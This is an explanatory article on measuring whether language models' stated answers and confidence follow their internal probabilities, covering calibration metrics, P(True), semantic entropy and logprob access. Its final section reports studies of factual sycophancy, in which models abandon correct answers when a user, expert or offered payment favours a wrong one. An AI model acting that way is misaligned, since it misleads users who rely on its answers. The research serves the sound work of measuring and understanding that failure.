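# Testing whether a language model's answers follow its internal confidence on verifiable facts

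## What would it mean for an answer to follow internal confidence?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, writes one of them, and repeats the process. If someone asks how sure it is, it generates its reply in the same way. Nothing in this procedure forces the confidence it states to match the probability it computed for its answer. For example, a model may give "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 as the capital of Australia, write "Canberra", and add that it is 99% certain.

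Researchers test for such disagreements mostly on factual questions whose answers anyone can look up. The disagreements matter in practice because users, and the software agents that act on a model's output, see only the text and not the probabilities behind it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. If the text doesn't match the probabilities, a reader cannot tell an answer the model is confident in from one that is close to a guess.

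### From text to a chosen token

Models read and write tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. At each step the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

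$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here *e* to the power 1.2 is about 3.32 and the four terms add up to about 7.49, so "all" gets a probability of 0.44. The others get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable, in this case "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would still turn up about eight times in a hundred. A setting called temperature changes the odds by dividing every logit by one number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 10 it falls to 0.27, with the other three close behind. The order of the four words stays the same throughout. (Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfident models, is the same division, with the number fitted so that the probabilities match accuracy better.)

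Sampling can produce an answer to which the model assigned a low probability, so a single answer is weak evidence about the model's probabilities.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model turns text into logits through a stack of processing layers. In a transformer, the standard design, the stack has anywhere from 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, an earlier draft of the textbook). For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, which each block reads and adds to. Researchers call this list a hidden state, an activation vector or the residual stream (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). After the last block, a single matrix multiplication turns the hidden state into logits. The logits concern only which token comes next, but the hidden states can also hold much other information.

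Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's hidden states hold. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from those states. To train one to detect correctness, researchers collect many answers, mark each as right or wrong, save the hidden state behind each one, and fit the classifier to predict the mark. Early probes looked for grammatical categories or sentence length, according to the history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) cautions that this does not mean the model uses it.

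Activation steering can test whether a model uses its internal confidence when it answers. Researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs, which alters the input to later layers, and check whether the output shifts as predicted. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as valuable for distinguishing causation from correlation, but fragile because its effect depends on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model's architecture.

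### Base and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with suitable responses. Preference alignment trains it to produce preferred responses, using pairs in which a person has usually labeled the better one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Papers on confidence often use "instruction-tuned" for any model that has gone through the later stages.

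The training stages reward different things. Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If a continuation occurs six times in ten, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 will receive a higher average penalty over many cases than one that gives it 0.6, so pretraining pushes probabilities towards real frequencies. Training on preferences does not push them this way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops this idea into a theory, which predicts that a base model's confidence in the meaning of its answers will match their accuracy on familiar kinds of data, provided the model can in effect predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. The theory gives no reason to expect a match after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule one out.

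### Four things, three comparisons

Any factual question involves four distinct things: the fact itself, the internal signal, the stated answer and the stated certainty. The internal signal, or internal confidence, is any estimate, based on the model's output probabilities, hidden states or repeated samples, of how strongly it favours an answer. With repeated samples, a researcher asks the same question many times and looks for contradictions. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as agreeing. The stated certainty may be a number, a category such as "high", or a hedge such as "I think". A number or category that the model gives on request is its reported confidence.

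Most of the research comes down to three comparisons among these.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

An answer is faithful when the certainty it expresses matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes this distinction in defining faithful calibration. For example, if a model has an internal confidence of 0.6 and writes that Australia's capital is "probably Sydney", it is faithful even though its answer is wrong.

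The last comparison is between confidence and later behaviour. The question is whether a model is more likely to change low-confidence answers when a user objects, or to withhold them when it has the option. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly a model favours the true answer over a particular false one under a neutral prompt, then records whether pressure makes it switch. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence a model reports depends more on whether it commits to an answer or withholds it than on whether the answer is correct.

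A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose four models each answer 100 questions, with an internal confidence of 0.9 in 50 "strong" answers and 0.6 in 50 "weak" ones. A user then objects to every answer, right or wrong. In each pair of figures, the first is for the strong answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Reported confidence | Answers dropped after the objection | Does internal confidence match the truth? | Do reports match internal confidence? | Does behaviour follow internal confidence? |
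|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 / 30 | 99% / 99% | 2 / 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 25 / 15 | 90% / 60% | 2 / 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 45 / 30 | 90% / 60% | 20 / 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 25 / 15 | 50% / 30% | 2 / 20 | No | No | Yes |

Model A looks fine to a researcher with access to its probabilities, but its stated confidence is useless to a user because it is always 99%. Model B's stated confidence matches its internal confidence, but both are far too high. An objection changes model C's strong answers as easily as its weak ones. Model D gets half of its strong answers and 30% of its weak ones right. Its stated confidence matches those rates, so it is calibrated even though it misstates the internal signal. Anyone who calls a model "well calibrated" therefore has to say which confidence they tested, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also insist.

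In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use softmax probabilities as a second measure of confidence, alongside the confidence the model reports. They explicitly decline to treat these probabilities as the model's true opinion and everything else as distortion. Doing so would be a mistake, because softmax probabilities can also be wrong about the world.

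### Why checkable facts, and what "knows" can mean

Measuring calibration requires marking each answer right or wrong, which is possible for a question about the capital of Rwanda but not for a request for a poem. Factual questions also make the probabilities easier to interpret. If a question has many acceptable answers, each may get a low probability because there are many good options, not because the model is uncertain. This problem partly remains even with one correct answer, because the probability is split between different wordings, such as "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali."

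Lucky guesses also complicate the test. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, chose questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors because each has a single answer that is hard to guess. Such choices narrow the evidence. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, observe that most experiments on uncertainty use short trivia answers, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to long, open-ended responses.

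Saying that a model "knows" a fact requires a working definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Whether such a model knows the capital depends on which philosophical definition of knowledge we use. A single generated answer is also a poor test, because the decoding method can produce a wrong answer even when the model gave a right one more probability. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by defining knowledge by whether the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which researchers can at least compute.

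### Correlation, ECE and AUROC

Three numbers turn up constantly in this research, and each can look good while another looks bad.

Correlation measures whether two signals rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's *r*, runs from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose four answers have internal confidence 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and reported confidence 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The numerator and denominator of *r* are both 0.01, so *r* is exactly 1. Yet every report is higher than the internal confidence, by 0.18 on average. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues note that two signals may be close simply because both fall in a narrow range, in which case neither is very informative about any particular answer. (Spearman's version of *r* applies the same formula to ranks.)

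Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives five answers at confidence 0.9, of which three are correct, and five at 0.5, of which four are correct. With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.6 and 0.8 − 0.5, both 0.3, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. If all ten answers go in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, and the ECE is zero. Real studies use more bins, but the ECE still depends on how they draw them, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

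AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If two correct answers have confidence 0.95 and 0.80, and two incorrect ones have 0.85 and 0.60, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores would not change it, because only their order matters. A model that reports 0.7 for everything and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, because its confidence is accurate on average, but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. AUROC can also be used for behaviour, by comparing "kept" and "dropped" answers instead of correct and incorrect ones.

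### An early finding, and what later training does to it

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest models were fairly well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

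The result depended heavily on the question format. The model had to see the options first, since otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability between them. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This limits the finding, because doing well on the ordinary format only requires a model to compare a few concrete options, which is easier than judging whether any one of them is true.

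Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models after RLHF. These seemed badly overconfident, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no single temperature could correct.

Tuning also worsens calibration in more recent models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised average ECE from about 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the questions were put in the chat format that these models normally use. The increase varied widely between models. With the chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter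 Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none in any of them.

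## How is internal confidence read from a model's output probabilities?

Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can measure its confidence, even if the developer hasn't published it. There are several methods, which can give quite different results for the same question. The main difficulty is working out the model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

### Choosing from a list

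The easiest case is a multiple-choice question with lettered options. The researcher runs the model on the question, stops before it writes anything, and looks up the logits for "A", "B", "C" and "D". A softmax over only those logits gives each option a probability:

$$P(a \mid \mathcal{A}) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of option *a* and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. Zhang and colleagues compute their softmax probabilities this way on classification tasks.

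Suppose a model chooses between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, with logits of 5.0 for Canberra and 3.0 for Sydney. Since *e* to the power 5 is about 148.4 and *e* to the power 3 is about 20.1, the probability of Canberra is 148.4 / (148.4 + 20.1), or about 88%.

This softmax includes only the answer options, so it can hide how much probability the model puts on other tokens. Suppose "The" has a logit of 9.0 because the model is about to write "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Among the three tokens, "The" then has a probability of 98%, and the two cities share the remaining 2%. The softmax over the options still gives Canberra 88%.

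Several tokens can also stand for the same option, such as "A" and "a". The evaluation notes in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describe many cases where adding up the probabilities of such tokens changed the top answer. For example, "B" can be the most probable single token even though "A" and "a" together are more probable than "B" and "b" together.

### The margin between two answers

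Often the useful comparison is between the correct answer and one particular wrong one. The log-probability margin is

$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

The probability of a token is $e^{z}/Z$, where *Z* is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the whole vocabulary. Its logarithm is therefore $z - \log Z$. If both answers are single tokens at the same position, they have the same *Z*, which cancels:

$$S = (z_a - \log Z) - (z_b - \log Z) = z_a - z_b$$

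The margin for Canberra over Sydney is therefore 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0, regardless of how probable "The" is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity and notes that the margin is a log-odds. Here, Canberra is *e*^2.0, or about 7.4, times as probable as Sydney.

With two options, the margin $S$ and the softmax probability contain the same information, because $P(a) = 1/(1+e^{-S})$. The margin is easier to use when a model is very confident, because margins of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, which look almost the same. This makes the margin useful for instruction-tuned models, whose probabilities Zhang and colleagues often found bunched near 1.

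Margins have their own distortions. Models tend to favour certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, which uses margins to study answers that flip under pressure, therefore averages each margin over both orders of the options. If Canberra leads by 3.0 when listed first and by 1.0 when listed second, the averaged margin is 2.0. Some models also produce generally larger logits than others, so a margin of 2.0 may not mean the same thing in two different models.

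### Temperature scaling

An 88% preference for Canberra doesn't mean that the model is right 88% of the time when it has such a preference. Temperature scaling tries to close this gap. With the fitted number written as τ, the softmax becomes

$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They read the logits for "a" and "b" right after the words "My answer is:", and used 40,000 questions to find the temperature that gave the lowest ECE. The best temperature was 3.3, which left an ECE of 0.09. Dividing the Canberra example's margin of 2.0 by 3.3 reduces it to 0.61 and lowers the preference from 88% to about 65%.

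With two options, scaling divides every margin by the same number, so the AUROC stays at 0.88 here. That number is fitted to a particular model and set of questions. Kumaran and colleagues kept 3.3 for their later experiments with this model, thereby assuming that the model is about as overconfident on other material.

### Answers of several tokens

Most answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

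$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

A researcher can feed a model any text, including an answer the model didn't produce, and read off the probability of each successive token. This procedure is called teacher forcing. *JET* (2026) uses it to score the text of each candidate answer instead of an arbitrary letter label.

Every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score lower. A common correction takes the geometric mean, as Gekhman and colleagues do in one of their measures:

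$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})\right)^{1/n}$$

Normalizing for length can change which answer scores higher. For example, if a one-token answer has probability 0.5 and each token of a four-token answer has probability 0.8, the short answer has the higher plain product (0.5 to 0.41), but the long one has the higher normalized score (0.8 to 0.5). Normalized scores also aren't probabilities, since they don't add up to 1 across all possible answers, and padding an answer with predictable words can raise its score.

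Neither formula accounts for alternative spellings. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "NYC", 0.30 to "New York City" and 0.35 to "Boston". Boston is the most probable string, although the model gives New York a total of 0.60. The ranking measure used by Gekhman and colleagues would score this example zero.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problems of spelling and length by turning every answer into a true-or-false question. The model first answers the question. The researchers then show it the question again with its own answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and compare the probabilities of the two labels:

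$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_{A}}}{e^{z_{A}} + e^{z_{B}}}$$

Some later work, including that of Gekhman and colleagues, uses the probability of the word "True" without dividing it by the combined probability of both options.

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more with short answers than with long ones such as computer code. For instance, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as ideas for the third US president, then ask whether "James Monroe" is correct.

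A model may be especially bad at judging its own mistakes, because it only produces answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability. P(True) also comes from a second prompt, so it can be low for an answer that the model gives almost every time.

### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Agreement among repeated samples is the share of *M* answers that match a given one:

$$\text{agreement}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_m \text{ means the same as } a]$$

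Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling requires only the model's text output, but it is imprecise. In ten samples, an answer that the model gives 70% of the time appears seven times on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The sampling temperature also changes how often each answer appears. In the two-city example, Canberra would appear in 88% of samples at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5, and all of them under greedy decoding.

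Sampling is also a poor way to measure the probability of rare answers. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each question and still had to add the reference answer by hand for 64% of questions on average. If an answer never appears in the samples, its probability could be one in 5,000 or one in a million.

Semantic entropy summarizes the whole spread of sampled answers, treating different wordings of one answer as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, which they check with a second language model. They then compute the entropy over clusters:

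$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

The probability of a cluster, *p(c)*, is the sum of its members' sequence probabilities. A discrete version needs no sequence probabilities and uses the cluster's share of the samples instead. Suppose that of ten sampled answers, seven mean "Canberra", two "Sydney" and one "Melbourne". The semantic entropy is 0.80. If the seven Canberra answers came in three wordings, used three, two and two times, the entropy over exact strings would be 1.56, and the model would look much less certain than it is.

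Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, using ten samples per question. Semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without clustering reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states 0.687.

The method misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned in training, because the samples all agree. It can also group answers incorrectly. In one case, the samples gave the launch date of a television service as either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

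### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the logits of option letters makes the most sense when the model is about to write a letter, but chat models often start with something else, such as "Sure!". In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and shuffled each question's options into ten orders. They used a trained classifier to extract the answer from each full reply, then compared it with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability.

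On MMLU, when models were instructed to give only a single letter, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in 51.4% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. The first-token method also made models look less accurate than their written answers showed. Llama 2 7B got 41.0% right in its written answers but 34.9% by first token.

Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the instruction on the survey questions. Stricter wording mostly reduced the mismatch between the first-token method's choice and the model's written answer. But when the prompt included the sample answer "Answer: C", the method picked "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. In some of the mismatches, the model refused to answer but the method still assigned it a letter.

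*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found a 56.8% mismatch between first-token and written answers for Gemma 7B, which usually began by repeating the word "Answer:". Reading a later token helped only slightly. Reordering the options changed answers more than typos or swapped words did. In the three models with a high mismatch, reordering changed first-token answers much more than written ones. In Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch of 10.2%, the two kinds of answer were about equally stable.

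Newer models still have this problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it was valid only 9.5% of the time. When they began the model's reply with a phrase ending in "my answer is:", a technique called prefilling, the figure rose to 99.3%. For Phi-4 14B, it rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Prefilling also improved Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 63.1% to 68.4% and reduced its calibration error, measured by a variant of ECE, from 0.206 to 0.129.

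Even without prefilling, choosing the most probable of the four letters gave the right answer 63.1% of the time, although a letter was rarely the most probable token overall. The correct letter can still rank above the other three when all four probabilities are very small.

Reading confidence from the probabilities of a fixed set of answers can fail when the model gives those answers almost no probability. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and several models answered it before making the forecast. For Qwen3-4B, the five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. A softmax over them still produced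 a normal-looking forecast, but its AUROC averaged 0.49 over three Qwen3 models, no better than guessing.

Prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62, but the forecasts still had a slightly worse mean squared error than always forecasting 50%.

Guo and colleagues found a related fault in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty. Its default version of P(True) reads the probability of the word "True" where the Qwen3 models (with their reasoning mode off) are about to write a letter or a label such as "(A". This version had an AUROC of 0.50 on MMLU and 0.47 on TriviaQA. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUROC to 0.66 and 0.86. This probably helps because the probability of "True" alone depends heavily on whether the model is about to write either word, and the comparison cancels that effect, as the margin does. On TriviaQA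 the repaired version beat all fourteen of the library's default estimators for single answers, so some poor published results for P(True) may come from how it was implemented.

Most of these faults are easy to check for. Researchers can add up the probabilities of all permitted answers at the position where they read the answer, and look at what the model would write there without restrictions. Guo and colleagues treat a median total below one half as a warning. They also advise checking that the options start with different tokens, since the first token can't distinguish them otherwise, and that the prompt isn't missing a final space. In Mistral 7B, a missing space made a blank the most common next token.

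Prefilling is a useful fix, but the researcher then measures how the model completes "my answer is", and that completion may differ from the answer the model would reach in its own words.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and the first token of that reasoning is a poor guide to the final answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), researchers made Gemma 4 31B start its solutions to school mathematics problems with different tokens, from the most probable to the twentieth most probable. In the instruction-tuned version, the top token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, but there was no comparable gap in accuracy. In the base version, accuracy fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the twentieth.

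One option is to turn reasoning off, where possible, and read the margin immediately. This measures the model's quick answer, which may differ from its answer after reasoning. Another option is to let the model finish reasoning and read the margin where the final answer begins. By then the reasoning usually contains the answer, so the model is mostly copying it, and the next token's probability can be near 1 even if a second run would reach a different conclusion.

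Sampling several complete runs and comparing their final answers avoids both problems. It captures uncertainty in the reasoning, but every sample requires a full run.

### What closed models expose

All measures that use logits or probabilities require access to these values, which the developers of closed commercial models often restrict. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, notes that OpenAI supplied log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most probable tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 did not support this. These 20 usually include the option letters. If a rival answer isn't on the list, its probability is at most that of the twentieth token, which gives a lower limit for the margin.

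Access to log-probabilities can also disappear. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In 2026, developers on Google's forum reported that the feature had stopped working for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*) and returned nothing for Gemini 3.6 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

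Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities depends on whether they reason. Reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, according to an error message a developer quotes in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do return them with reasoning set to "none", but a user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that the list comes back empty if the reply has to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI's reasoning models also generally reject sampling settings such as temperature, according to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. Researchers can still ask such a model the same question many times, but they can't control how random its answers are.

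Repeated sampling is therefore often the only option. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4 because the model did not expose probabilities at the time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 factual claims, and turned each claim into questions that the model answered several times. The discrete version of semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

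### What each measure can stand for

The choice of measure should depend on the question a researcher wants to answer.

| Measure | What it can stand for | What it cannot stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over options | How strongly the model favours one listed option over the others | Confidence that any listed option is true |
| Margin | Preference for one answer over one named rival | Preference over rivals nobody named |
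| Sequence probability | The chance of producing one exact wording | Confidence in a fact that has several wordings |
| Length-normalized score | How predictable the answer is per token | A probability |
| P(True) | How the model rates an answer shown to it | The chance that it would give that answer |
| Sampling agreement | How often an answer recurs at a given temperature | Accuracy, if the model repeats its errors |
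| Semantic entropy | How widely the answers vary in meaning | Which of the meanings is correct |

When a user presses a model to accept a particular wrong answer, the margin is the natural measure of confidence because it compares the two answers in dispute.

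## Does a larger margin for the truth prevent a flip under pressure?

A larger margin prevents flips as long as the pressure doesn't grow with it. When a wrong suggestion appears in the same prompt as the question, it usually affects weakly and firmly held answers by a similar amount, so the model mostly keeps its firm answers. But many models drop firm answers almost as readily as weak ones when a user objects to an answer they have already given.

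Most studies report only a flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model gives up under pressure. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, instead measures how strongly a model favoured the truth before the pressure and how far the pressure shifted that preference.

### The condition for a flip

De Marez and colleagues study factual sycophancy, which means giving up a correct, checkable answer because a user or a cited authority favours a wrong one. Each of their prompts offers a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*. The truth margin $S_0$ is $\log P(a) - \log P(b)$ under a neutral prompt. After the researchers add some form of pressure *t*, the same difference becomes $S_t$. The margin shift is the change between the two:

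$$\Delta S_t = S_t - S_0$$

The size of this shift is the push. A flip means that the model favoured the truth before the pressure and the wrong answer after it, so $S_0 > 0$ and $S_t < 0$. Since $S_t = S_0 + \Delta S_t$, this requires

$$-\Delta S_t > S_0$$

In words, an answer flips only when the push towards the wrong answer exceeds the truth margin. Suppose that three models all prefer Canberra to Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a user then insists on Sydney:

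| Truth margin | Push | Margin after pressure | Probability of Canberra | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 88% → 27% | Yes |
| 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 99.8% → 88% | No |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 88% → 73% | No |

The model with a margin of 6.0 shifts further than the one that flips, but it keeps its answer because its margin is larger than the shift, so a flip rate would not show that it moved.

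A larger push can lower a probability by less than a smaller one does. The push of 4.0 lowers the probability of Canberra by 12 percentage points, while the push of 1.0 lowers it by 15. This is another reason to work in logits, the units of the margin.

### Which kinds of pressure work

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. For each question they took from PlausibleQA, a dataset that supplies plausible wrong answers, they used five two-option prompts, each pairing the correct answer with a different wrong one.

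To exclude facts the model didn't know, the researchers kept a pair of answers only if the model favoured the correct one under the neutral prompt and also answered the question correctly in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. The median question that passed had 19 correct attempts, and only 6.6% had just one. About 147,000 observations remained.

The researchers then added one of 13 manipulations to each prompt. Eight of these endorsed the wrong answer:

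| Pressure towards the wrong answer | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses it | 55% |
| The user believes it, at four levels from "very unsure" to "very sure" | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| A random person vouches for it | 46% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| A majority favours it | 21% |

The other five were controls that added social context without favouring an answer. In four, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, and in the fifth the user offered a reward without saying what for. All five had flip rates below 1%. The manipulations ranked in much the same order across models.

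These controls show that social context alone doesn't unsettle the models, but they don't show that an endorsement is necessary, because none of them mentions the wrong answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They put a single sentence before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it pushed 13 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, toward the named answer. One of the sentences was "One of the listed options is B". On MMLU, this sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Much of what looks like deference to an authority may therefore be a response to seeing an answer named.

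The ranking of sources also depends on the models and the wording. In the main experiments of Yao and colleagues, which used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a user who insisted on an answer influenced the models more than a professor who stated it. The professor's influence grew relative to the user's in larger models.

### Probabilities move towards the answer a user mentions

Mentioning an answer also affects commercial models. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) posed as a student and asked five OpenAI models all 14,042 MMLU test questions. In some versions the student mentioned one or two options, which varied by question, as in "Is it C?" or "I'm thinking it's either A or D". GPT-4.1 nano lost 15 percentage points of accuracy when the student mentioned wrong answers, and gained almost as much when the student suggested the right one.

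For GPT-4.1 nano, Arvin also recorded the probability of each option. On one question whose correct answer was B, the model gave B 63.7% and C 20.7% when the student mentioned no answer. When the student suggested C, B fell to about 1% and C rose to 98.9%. B's margin over C therefore went from 1.1 to about −4.6, a shift of roughly 5.7. When the student mentioned A and D instead, D rose from 14.2% to 99.9%.

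When a model changed its answer, it usually changed to one that the student had mentioned. GPT-4.1 nano did this on 18.8% of questions and moved to some other answer on 2.8%. For GPT-4o the figures were 4.4% and 2.6%. (These include changes from a wrong answer to a correct one.)

Options that began with very high or very low probabilities barely moved. Arvin suggests that more capable models resist because they are better at telling plausible answers from implausible ones. But the same pattern would appear if pressure shifted every option's logit by the same amount, whatever its starting probability. A shift of 2 logits raises an option at 50% to 88%, but one at 0.1% to only 0.7%.

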